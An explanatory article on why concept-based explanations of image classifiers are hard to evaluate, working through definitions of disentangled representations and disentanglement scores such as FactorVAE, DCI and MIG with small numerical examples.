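# Why concept-based explanations are hard to evaluate: disentanglement scores and human understanding

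## Concept-based explanations and what has to be evaluated

A concept-based explanation describes how a neural network behaves in terms of properties that people have words for, such as "striped", "red" or "dark background". It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use, check or repair them. The network is usually an image classifier, which computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An explanation should let a person see why that class scored highest.

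Older explanations of image classifiers work at the level of pixels. A saliency map, for instance, colours each pixel by how strongly the classifier's score depends on it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) illustrates the weakness of such maps with a photograph of a red sports car that a model labels "positive". The map highlights the car but doesn't show whether the label depends on the car itself, its redness or its sportiness, so the user cannot predict how the model will label other images.

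There is some evidence that concepts do better here. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment on images with text captions, such as a picture of a cab with the word "cab" underneath. One model relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 50 people had to work out which relied on which. With saliency maps, 52% got it right, about what guessing would give, but with concept scores they were almost always right. It was an easy case, since there were only two candidate concepts and the experimenters had chosen both.

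### Representations, dimensions and generative factors

A neural network turns an input into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. Each list is a representation of the input, and each number in it is a dimension. Ordinary training does not require any single dimension to stand for something a person would recognise.

A generative factor is a property that someone varied to produce the data. Researchers know the factors exactly only when someone controlled how the data were made, typically by having a program draw every image. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, list the factors of two standard datasets. dSprites shows a white shape on black and combines three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, which makes 737,280 images. 3D Shapes varies the hue of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape,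 and the orientation. Ordinary photographs have no such list. When Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, moved from 3D Shapes to photographs of birds, they could no longer compute their main score, so they compared their concepts with human annotations of the birds.

Roughly, a representation is disentangled if each of its dimensions carries information about at most one generative factor, and entangled otherwise.

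Much of the research on disentanglement uses autoencoders, which learn a representation without labels. *Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) defines an autoencoder as a network that learns to reconstruct its input. An encoder E compresses an input x into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder D reconstructs an approximation of x from that list. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error ‖D(E(x)) − x‖². Because the list is short, the encoder cannot copy the whole input and has to keep the information most useful for reconstructing it.

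This pressure alone does not guarantee meaningful dimensions. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, suggests that it encourages them, so that one direction in a representation of speech might carry the speaker's identity and another the emotional tone. But Lu also describes how an encoder of unlimited power could number the training images from 1 to N, and the decoder could look up each image by its number. Reconstruction would then be perfect even though the single dimension had no meaning.

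A variational autoencoder adds a constraint. For each input the encoder outputs a probability distribution over representations, usually a bell curve with its own mean and variance for each dimension. The decoder then works from a random draw z out of that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards good reconstruction. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it penalises the encoder's distribution q(z|x) for differing from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is normally a standard bell curve with independent dimensions. The penalty keeps the space smooth, so that neighbouring points decode to similar images. One can then change a single dimension, decode the result and see how the image changes. Kingma and Welling, who invented the method, note in *An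 Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) that researchers have used it extensively to search for disentangled factors. Several variants, such as the β-VAE, change the weight of the penalty or add further terms to try to separate the factors more cleanly.

### Three ways of obtaining concepts

The most direct way to define a concept is to collect examples of it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a trained classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst gathers pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the representations at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier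 to tell the two sets of representations apart. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, and moving a representation along v makes it more "striped".

TCAV measures influence by checking, for each zebra photograph, whether a tiny step along v would raise the zebra score. It would if ∇h(a) · v is positive, where h is the zebra score as a function of the representation a. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this number is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

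A concept direction captures whatever its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to pictures of chief executives and used it to rank photographs of stripes, the three highest-ranked showed pinstripes. They also point out that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular, so moving along one also means moving partly along the other.

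A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the network itself. In the version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied, one part of the network predicts a fixed set of named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays the concepts were ten clinical signs, among them bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer was a grade of osteoarthritis. For photographs of birds there were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and 200 species. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one value and watch the grade change. (The edit shows how the model depends on the concept. It does not show that bone spurs cause arthritis.)

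The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a slightly smaller error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale), while on the birds it misclassified 19.9% of images against 17.5%. However, someone has to annotate the training data with every concept. A concept's value may also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as concept leakage.

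The remaining approach looks for concepts in the network's own representations, without concept labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) proposes ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments and groups those whose representations in the network lie close together. It discards outliers and ranks the remaining groups by their TCAV scores. Nearly every photograph of a police van contains asphalt, for example, so pieces of asphalt should form a group, while a patch of grass from a single photograph should be discarded. The analyst still makes choices that affect the result. By default, the interactive tool in *ConceptExplainer* (2022) takes 50 images per class, cuts each at three resolutions and forms ten groups, although the data don't establish that a class has ten concepts. A person then has to look at each group and name it.

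*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a similar choice among models with built-in concepts. Using labels gives precise control over the concepts, while omitting them allows concepts to be discovered automatically.

All these methods produce concepts of the same form. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and describes all three approaches in those terms. It models discovery methods as an autoencoder placed inside the network, which translates a representation into concepts and back. The paper proves that the network's output changes little if the reconstructed representation is close to the original and the later layers do not amplify small differences too strongly.

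That is a guarantee of faithfulness, meaning that the concepts account for what the model really computes, but it doesn't require that anyone can recognise them. A set of concepts could reproduce every output exactly and still be unintelligible, and the explanation would then fail at its purpose. Evaluating a concept-based explanation therefore has to include testing whether people understand it.

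### A traffic light at night

Leemann and colleagues open with a real mistake by ResNet50, a widely used classifier that comes with the PyTorch software library. It labelled a photograph of a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. In their simplified explanation, the concept "darkness" contributes to the wrong answer. A user can then check the jack-o'-lantern pictures and will find that most of them have a dark background. The network has learned a correlation between darkness and the jack-o'-lantern label that has nothing to do with pumpkins themselves. The user can now predict further errors on night scenes and try a remedy, such as adding pictures of jack-o'-lanterns in daylight.

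The original explanation lists weights and activations for the strongest concepts, and multiplying the two gives each concept's contribution. The dark-image concept added about 0.46 to the jack-o'-lantern score (0.24 × 1.92) but only 0.29 to the traffic-light score. The concept for traffic lights and boulevards, which should have decided the classification, added 0.29 to the score for the correct class.

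An invented example shows what an entangled explanation would hide. Let d be the darkness of an image and g the amount of orange glow in it, and suppose the jack-o'-lantern score is exactly 2d, so glow has no effect on it. The night photograph has d = 1 and g = 0.5, so its score is 2. If the representation has one dimension for darkness and one for glow, the explanation is "darkness 2, glow 0".

Now suppose that the two dimensions are d + g and d − g. The score is still their sum, and the explanation correctly lists a contribution of 1.5 from the first and 0.5 from the second. But a user who looks up images with a high value on the first dimension will find dark pictures with an orange glow, and may well conclude that the glow of the lamp misled the classifier. In fact, the glow doesn't affect the score. Without it, the contributions become 1 and 1, and the score stays at 2. The explanation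 is faithful, yet it can mislead the user about the cause of the error. Mixtures like this are common. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ordinary networks tend to entangle concepts so thoroughly that tracing the influence of any one of them becomes intractable.

In the real example, the original explanation described the "darkness" concept as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires". Leemann and colleagues renamed it for their opening figure after noticing that it was active on very dark images. With the first label, a user would have looked for flames in a picture of a traffic light. Separating the dimensions would not have prevented that, because the problem was in matching a dimension to a word.

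### From a score to a claim about people

Cases like this one make disentanglement look like the property that explanations need, and researchers have devised scores to measure it. To get from such a score to a claim about human understanding takes three premises:

1. People understand a representation better the more disentangled it is.
2. Disentanglement scores measure how disentangled a representation is.
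3. The generative factors used for scoring are concepts that the person has.

Therefore a high score shows that people will understand an explanation built on the representation.

Leemann and colleagues state the first premise outright, writing that user understanding is strongly linked to disentanglement and citing a 2021 study of generative models by Andrew Ross and colleagues. This premise is comparative, so it supports at most the conclusion that people will find the higher-scoring of two representations easier to understand. It does not show whether an explanation is clear enough for a radiologist to catch a wrong diagnosis, which is what the radiologist needs to know.

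The second premise is that a disentanglement score measures how well a representation separates the factors, and it could be false even if the first premise were true. The score is calculated from the representation and a table of factors, and it may rise or fall because of something other than that separation.

The third premise seems safe for dSprites, whose factors almost anyone can name, but it is less certain elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues describe a doctor and a patient who need different explanations of the same prediction, since the word "intraepithelial" may be essential to the doctor but gibberish to the patient. Kazhdan and colleagues observe that in most practical settings nobody knows the true factors, so human annotators label the factors as they perceive them. A representation might separate the true factors perfectly and still have dimensions that a particular user can't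 name.

The scores are attractive because computing them requires no participants. Anyone with a representation and a table of factors can compute them for every new model. Leemann and colleagues trained and analysed more than 300 representations in this way, which took about 124 days of GPU time. In one test, their method raised the average score of a β-VAE from 0.497 to 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not ask anyone to use the resulting explanations, and they leave the effect of better concepts on explanations to future work.

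## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

Most researchers start from the idea of one factor per dimension, but Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) note in *Enriching Disentanglement* that no formal definition is universally accepted and that researchers usually treat disentanglement as a combination of several requirements. A representation can meet some of these requirements but not others.

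### One factor per dimension, one dimension per factor

Zhang and Sugiyama give an exact form to the requirement of one factor per dimension, which they call modularity. Suppose two factors y₁ and y₂ determine an image, and an encoder turns the image into two numbers z₁ and z₂. The representation is modular if z₁ depends only on y₁ and z₂ only on y₂. If each factor is either 0 or 1, there are four possible images. One of their examples encodes them like this:

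(0,0) → (1,2), (0,1) → (3,4), (1,0) → (5,6), (1,1) → (7,8).

Changing y₂ alone moves z₁ from 1 to 3, so z₁ depends on both factors and the representation is not modular. The encodings (1,2), (1,4), (5,2) and (5,4) would be modular, because y₁ alone would determine whether z₁ is 1 or 5, and y₂ alone would determine whether z₂ is 2 or 4.

An encoder that gives every image the same two numbers is also modular, but it is useless. Zhang and Sugiyama therefore treat informativeness as a separate requirement, meaning that different factor values must produce different representations.

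Completeness is the converse of modularity and requires each factor to be encoded in a single dimension. In the non-modular example, z₁ takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its value alone is enough to work out both factors. A representation consisting only of z₁ would be complete and informative but entangled.

A representation can also be modular without being complete. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, mention an angle θ encoded as cos θ and sin θ, a natural choice because 359° and 1° are almost the same orientation but far apart as numbers. This encoding is modular because each dimension carries information only about the angle, but it is not complete because both dimensions are needed to determine the angle. An explanation built on them would list two contributions for rotation, and the reader would have to add them up.

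Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, object that even a modular, complete and informative representation may be hard to interpret. A dimension may capture all of one listed factor and none of the others, yet also respond to something unlisted. They require the dimension and the factor to determine each other exactly, and the dimension to be statistically independent of all other dimensions. They concede that independence is hard to achieve with real data. Men are more likely than women to have both beards and short hair, so the dimensions for beards and hair length will be correlated even if each captures only its own factor.

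### The causal definition

Suter and colleagues deal with correlated factors by asking what happens when someone changes one of them. In their example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated in the data, but repainting an object does not change its shape.

Two things can be disentangled here, and Marconato and colleagues keep them apart. The variables themselves are disentangled if forcing some of them to new values has no effect on the others. In symbols, for factors G₁ to Gₙ with common causes C,

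p(Gᵢ | C, do(G_J ← g′)) = p(Gᵢ | C),

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the factors in the group J, which does not include Gᵢ, to the values g′. This is a fact about how the data arise, before any network sees them. A representation of those variables is disentangled if every dimension has some factor that shields it: as long as that factor stays fixed, the dimension keeps its value however the experimenter changes the others.

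Forcing the change matters because observation alone can be misleading. Suppose the printer makes nearly all cubes red and nearly all balls blue. A dimension that responds only to colour will predict shape very well, so by the informational definition it carries information about both colour and shape. But its value does not change when an experimenter replaces a red cube with a red ball, so by the causal definition it is a clean colour dimension.

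### The symmetry-based definition

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from the changes an object can undergo. They imagine a grid with one object that moves horizontally or vertically and changes colour around a circle of hues. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. Moving it sideways affects neither its height nor its colour. The changes form a mathematical group G that splits into three independent subgroups, G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c.

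A representation f is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions. First, every change t in the world must have a matching change in the representation, so that f(t·w) = t·f(w) for every state w of the world. Moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change. Second, the representation must divide into subspaces, each affected by only one subgroup.

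A subspace may have several dimensions, so the definition doesn't require completeness. When Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on such a grid, three of its dimensions roughly followed the two positions and the colour but lost their circular structure. Their alternative preserves this structure by representing each factor with two numbers, much like the cosine and sine of an angle.

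The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as separate dimensions for an object's rotation about each of three axes. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order, so all the rotations have to share one subspace. *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) concludes that, for flat pictures, no representation can disentangle shifting a portrait from rotating it about a fixed point of the grid, because the order again matters.

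### Identifiability

These definitions describe a goal but do not guarantee that a training method will reach it. Such a guarantee is called identifiability. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a class of permitted changes. If an image is made from the true factors and then encoded, the resulting dimensions must equal those factors, apart from a change in that class. The table gives examples of the three standard classes, using the factors from the night photograph, darkness d and orange glow g.

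| Class | What may differ from the true factors | Possible result for (d, g) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Order, sign and scale | (3g, −2d) |
| Elementwise nonlinear | Order, and each factor may pass through its own invertible function | (g³, eᵈ) |
| Affine | Any invertible linear mixture, plus constants | (d + g, d − g + 1) |

If the dimensions are only permuted and rescaled, each one still stands for one factor. This also holds for elementwise nonlinear changes, although equal steps along a dimension no longer mean equal steps in the factor. An affine guarantee is much weaker because it allows the misleading mixture d + g and d − g. A proof that a method is "identifiable" is therefore little help to a reader of explanations until they know which class of transformations it allows.

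### Why images alone are not enough

No method that learns from images alone can guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each following a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a program draw images from them. Now rotate the pair by 45°:

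u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. So u and v have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂.

Someone could write a second program that takes u and v as its factors, converts them back into z₁ = (u − v)/√2 and z₂ = (u + v)/√2, and then runs the first program. Both programs produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a method trained only on images cannot determine which program made them. Suppose the method learns one dimension for z₁ and one for z₂. That representation is disentangled for the first program but entangled for the second, because changing u alone changes both dimensions.

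The full proof covers any number of independent continuous factors. It converts each factor to a Gaussian, applies a rotation that mixes them all, and converts the results back.

Unsupervised methods can still succeed, but only when assumptions built into the method fit the data. In variational autoencoders, the encoder usually ignores covariances between dimensions, which makes some rotations preferable to others. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that disentanglement broadly increased with β, the weight on the penalty term, when the encoder ignored these covariances, but not when it modelled them.

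Whether the preferred rotation matches the factors depends on the data. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) found that in standard datasets the factors happen to vary the images in ways that suit variational autoencoders. When they altered the images slightly but preserved the factors, the leading variational methods failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-variational method did as well as before.

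Results vary widely even on unaltered data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. Success on dSprites is therefore weak evidence that the same method will separate the factors in x-rays or street scenes.

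### Recovering concepts from a trained network

Leemann and colleagues start from a trained network and assume that it encodes K factors z linearly, so that its representation is e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. Under this assumption, the representation already gives the factors up to an affine change. To undo the mixing, they need a matrix M for which Me equals z up to order and scale, and they give four sets of conditions under which finding one is possible.

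Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the representations are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in the network. Leemann and colleagues consider this last condition unlikely in practice.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions, which need not be perpendicular. It can recover the factors only if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. If two independent Gaussian factors have equal variance, rotating them by 45° produces another independent pair, which ICA cannot distinguish from the original.

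Their own two methods allow any distribution of the factors, including correlated ones, and rely on how the factors affect the pixels. Under the disjoint mechanisms condition, a small change in one factor affects only pixels that no other factor affects in that image. A bird's wings and legs, for example, occupy different parts of a photograph. The encoder must also ignore any change in the image that the factors could not have caused. The method searches for concepts that depend on separate sets of pixels. This can resolve the ambiguity between the two programs above, because if z₁ and z₂ control separate pixels, u and v each affect both sets and violate the condition.

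The independent mechanisms condition is weaker because it allows two factors to affect the same pixels, as long as their patterns of change are perpendicular when each is written as a list of numbers, one per pixel. Recovering the factors then also requires that the relative strength of their effects differ between at least two images. Otherwise, a method might divide the sky into upper and lower halves when the true factors are the left and right halves.

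Leemann and colleagues first tested the theorems on two artificial datasets. FourBars has three bars that change shade and one that moves, all affecting different pixels with equal strength. ColorBar has a single bar that changes colour, width and position. As predicted, only the disjoint-mechanisms method recovered the factors perfectly on FourBars, and only the independent-mechanisms method did so on ColorBar.

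For the main experiment, they resampled 3D Shapes so that two of its six factors, such as floor colour and background colour, tended to take similar values. They used three such pairs and four types of variational autoencoder, with five random seeds each. They applied all four recovery methods to the learned representations and compared the scores with those of the autoencoders' original dimensions.

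The disjoint-mechanisms method scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations. Its two largest gains were 29% and 28%, and the other nine were between 2% and 15%. In the twelfth, it lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

The ranking also changed with the type of network. On an image classifier trained without correlated factors, ICA scored 0.652 and the disjoint-mechanisms method 0.369. With the strongest correlation, the disjoint-mechanisms method scored slightly higher, at 0.435 against 0.409. Analysts who don't know the factors can't directly check how correlated they are, so they have no sure way to choose the right method. Leemann and colleagues also acknowledge that most real images do not strictly satisfy their conditions on pixels.

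### Position along diagonals

All these results assume a list of true factors. Wu and Wang (2020), in *Disentangling Action Sequences*, show how much the results depend on that list. They trained a β-VAE on pictures of a small rectangle at different positions on a square canvas. When the rectangle lay flat, one dimension learned its horizontal position and another its vertical position. When they tilted it by 45°, the dimensions instead followed the direction of its long side and the perpendicular direction, although the labels were still horizontal and vertical position.

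The second representation is entangled when judged by those labels. Moving the rectangle sideways changes both dimensions, so the representation fails to meet the requirement of one factor per dimension, completeness, and the causal definition.

Higgins and colleagues would accept it, since they allow any rotation of the position axes. Their definition requires separate directions for separate changes, but these directions don't have to coincide with the dimensions. By the same reasoning, it accepts d + g and d − g for the night photograph: darkness moves the representation along one diagonal and glow along the other. That is too permissive for explanations that people read one dimension at a time. (Higgins and colleagues say their definition agrees with earlier ones in requiring one factor per dimension, but this holds only if the dimensions are chosen to run along the subspaces.)

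However, the stricter definitions may be too strict here. A user can easily describe a shape moving towards the upper right, while a blend of darkness and glow is harder to recognise. Both representations are mixed in the same way mathematically, but the first is probably easier to understand.

### Voltage, current and resistance

In a circuit described by Joshi and colleagues, the list of factors itself is the difficulty. Current flows through a resistor, and sensors record the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. All four are real quantities, but two laws connect them:

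R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α depends on the material. T and I determine R and V, so the four entries in the list have only two degrees of freedom.

Suppose one dimension of a representation tracks the voltage exactly. If all four quantities are on the list, this dimension also carries information about current and resistance, so it counts as entangled even though it measures a single physical quantity. If the list contains only T and I, the dimension is a mixture of the two. If the list contains only V and I, the dimension is disentangled, and a dimension that tracks resistance would be a mixture, V/I.

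The causal definition cannot apply to all four quantities at once, because nobody can change the current while holding both voltage and resistance fixed. We have to choose two that can be set separately, and the choice depends on the equipment. They could be T and I if the power supply fixes the current, or T and V if it fixes the voltage.

### Who decides which factors count

Higgins and colleagues assume that the world divides naturally into factors, and suggest that a learner could discover them by acting on things and observing what stays the same. Gravity, for instance, makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement. That would be a reason to prefer horizontal and vertical position to diagonals, but in the circuit, what an action does still depends on the power supply. Do and Tran leave the choice to people, describing the concepts in a disentangled representation as "defined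 by humans". According to Joshi and colleagues, the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation.

In most experiments, whoever wrote the program that draws the images chooses the list of factors. A representation can therefore be called disentangled, and scored for it, only relative to that list. If Wu and Wang had labelled their tilted rectangles by diagonal position, the same network would have counted as disentangled.

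## How disentanglement is scored

Researchers at first judged disentanglement by eye. They looked at latent traversals, the rows of images that a decoder produces as one dimension changes step by step. If only the object's size changed along the row, the dimension seemed to stand for size. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) still described visual inspection as the standard method of evaluation.

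Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, accepted that traversals can show when a model has failed to disentangle, but considered them unsuitable for comparing algorithms. A fair comparison would require a person to assess many traversals, covering several images, random seeds and stages of training, which they considered "too time-consuming and subjective". They wanted a number that a program could compute to rank training algorithms, not to predict whether someone will understand an explanation.

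*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) sorts disentanglement scores into three families. Intervention-based scores measure which dimensions of the representation stay constant when a factor is held fixed. Predictor-based scores come from training a model to predict the factors from the representation and examining which dimensions it relies on. Information-based scores estimate how much information each dimension carries about each factor.

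The night photograph is a small test case for all of them. Let darkness d and orange glow g each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The ideal representation is then (d, g).

### Holding one factor fixed

The oldest of the widely used scores came with the β-VAE, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a factor at random, say darkness.
2. Draw pairs of images that have the same darkness but otherwise vary freely.
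3. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in every dimension, and average over the pairs. This gives one list of numbers, labelled "darkness".
4. Repeat this many times for all factors, then train a linear classifier to work out from each list which factor was fixed. Its accuracy is the score.

For the representation (d, g), fixing darkness gives an average difference of 0 in the first dimension and about 0.5 in the second, because two random images differ in glow half the time. Fixing glow gives the reverse. The classifier can always tell the two cases apart, so the score is 100%. Random guessing would score 50% with these two factors, or 1/K with K factors.

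Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in this procedure. Suppose the representation is (d, noise), which contains nothing about glow. Fixing darkness still gives about (0, 0.5), while fixing glow gives about (0.5, 0.5). The classifier can learn that if darkness varied, the fixed factor must have been glow, and it again reaches 100%. Kim and Mnih show that this happened with a β-VAE trained on simple shapes. The model captured horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored orientation, and it still got a perfect score.

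The replacement is usually called the FactorVAE score. It first divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so scale makes no difference. It then holds one factor fixed across a batch of images, encodes them and records which dimension varies least. After many batches, it matches each dimension with the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is the share of batches for which this matching gives the right factor. Unlike the linear classifier, the matching has no training settings to adjust.

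For (d, noise), the first dimension always varies least when darkness is fixed. When glow is fixed, neither dimension is constant, so which one varies least is random, and the matching is right about half the time. The score is therefore about 75% instead of 100%.

Both procedures need many images that share exactly the same value of one factor. A program that draws images can supply them easily. With a fixed collection of photographs, someone has to divide the factor's range into bins and treat all the values in a bin as equal.

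### Predicting the factors

Eastwood and Williams proposed reporting separate scores for disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I), together known as DCI. Carbonneau and colleagues call these properties modularity, compactness and explicitness. They consider DCI the best all-round choice when a random forest makes the predictions, although it was by far the slowest score they tested.

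The first step is to train a probe, a model that predicts each factor from all the dimensions. The trained probe gives a table R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j. For a linear regression, the importances are the absolute values of the weights. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has its own standard measure of importance. The importances for each factor are scaled to add up to 1.

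Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas for K factors and L dimensions. For disentanglement, divide each row of R by its total to get shares Pᵢⱼ, and measure how spread out they are by their entropy:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

Dᵢ is 1 if dimension i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall D is an average over dimensions, weighted by how much each contributes to the predictions, so a dimension the probe doesn't use has no effect on D.

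Completeness applies the same idea to the columns:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.

Cⱼ is 1 if one dimension is enough to predict factor j and 0 if all dimensions contribute equally. The overall C is the unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's scaled average prediction error. Carbonneau and colleagues use 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, because two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6.

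For the representation (d, g), R has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so D, C and I are all 1.

Now mix the dimensions slightly:

z₁ = 0.9d − 0.1g, z₂ = 0.9g − 0.1d.

A linear probe can recover darkness exactly as (0.9z₁ + 0.1z₂)/0.8, and glow in the same way with z₁ and z₂ swapped. The rows of R are therefore (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The entropy of each row is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469,

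so D ≈ 0.53, and C is the same. Entropy rises steeply at first, which is why a share of only 10% for the wrong factor costs almost half the score. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, D would already be down to 0.12. A D of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the factors are half mixed.

Rotating the axes by 45° gives the dimensions d + g and d − g, apart from scale and sign. The probe recovers darkness as half their sum and glow as half their difference. All four importances are 0.5, so D and C are both 0, but I is still 1 because no information is lost.

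Finally, suppose the representation contains darkness twice, as (d, d, g). Each dimension still matters for only one factor, so D is 1. If the probe relies equally on the two copies, the importances for darkness are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the completeness of darkness is 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37. Glow still has a completeness of 1, so the average C is about 0.68.

When a representation contains duplicates of a factor, the completeness score (C) depends on the probe. Carbonneau and colleagues tested four factors, each copied once, for eight dimensions in total. With a random forest, C was 0.7, close to the 0.67 that the formula gives for equal importances. With lasso, a linear regression that favours weights of zero, C was 1.0 because only one copy of each factor was used. C also depends on the number of dimensions. One extra copy reduces a factor's completeness to 0.37 when there are three dimensions,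 but only to 0.67 when there are eight.

### How easily a probe can extract the factors

D and I treat the rotated representation very differently, one giving it 0 and the other 1. Eastwood and colleagues added a further score, explicitness (E), for how powerful a probe has to be to recover the factors. (This is not what Carbonneau and colleagues mean by explicitness.)

To compute it, one trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, for example decision trees of increasing depth, and plots the prediction error of each. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest error that any of the probes reaches. Then

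E = 1 − A / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where κ_min and κ_max are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_base is the error of a trivial guess such as the factor's average, and ℓ_best is the lowest possible error. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the trivial guess to the best possible value as capacity grows.

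Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding objects, with seven known factors. One of their representations was an almost even mixture of the true factor values. With neural networks as probes, it scored 0.13 for D and 0.22 for C, but 1.0 for both I and E. With random forests, E fell to 0.72, presumably because a decision tree splits on one dimension at a time and can't easily undo a mixture. The probe also had a large effect on D, which for the raw pixels was 0.22 with neural networks and 0.84 with random forests.

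They also checked whether the scores predict how useful a representation is. They trained 30 autoencoders and tested simple predictors on 14 tasks based on the same robot photographs. For linear predictors, average performance had a correlation of 0.96 with E and much weaker correlations with D and C. However, every task was to predict either a weighted sum of the factors or whether one factor was above its median. E measures how easily a probe recovers the factors, so it was almost certain to predict success on such tasks.

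A high E also does not mean that people will find the dimensions easy to interpret. A linear model can separate d and g by adding and subtracting the dimensions d + g and d − g, but those same dimensions could mislead a user about the cause of an error.

### Measuring shared information

In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) found the classifier-based scores ad hoc and sensitive to their settings, so they introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which does not need a probe.

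The mutual information of two variables is the drop in uncertainty about one of them when the other becomes known. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives the formula

I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z|c),

in which the entropy H(z) measures the uncertainty about z at the outset, and H(z|c) measures what remains once c is known. The difference is zero only if the two variables are independent. Darkness has an entropy of 1 bit, since it is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

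For each factor, the gap is the difference between the amounts of information carried by the two dimensions most informative about it, divided by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of this gap over all factors. For (d, g), the first dimension carries 1 bit about darkness and the second carries none, so the gap is 1. The gap for glow is also 1.

Chen and colleagues used the gap, rather than the highest value alone, to penalise both rotation and duplication. After the 45° rotation, d + g can be 0, 1 or 2. A value of 0 or 2 determines whether the picture is dark, but a value of 1, which occurs half the time, gives no information about darkness. The dimension therefore carries half a bit about darkness. The other dimension, d − g, also carries half a bit, so the gap is 0. If the representation contains darkness twice, both copies carry 1 bit and the gap for darkness is again 0. Ten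 copies would give the same result, because only the top two dimensions count.

The gap does not measure whether one dimension carries several factors. For example, in the representation (2d + g, noise), the first dimension is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to one combination of darkness and glow. This dimension carries 1 bit about each factor and the noise carries none, so both gaps are 1 and the MIG is perfect, even though the only useful dimension is entangled.

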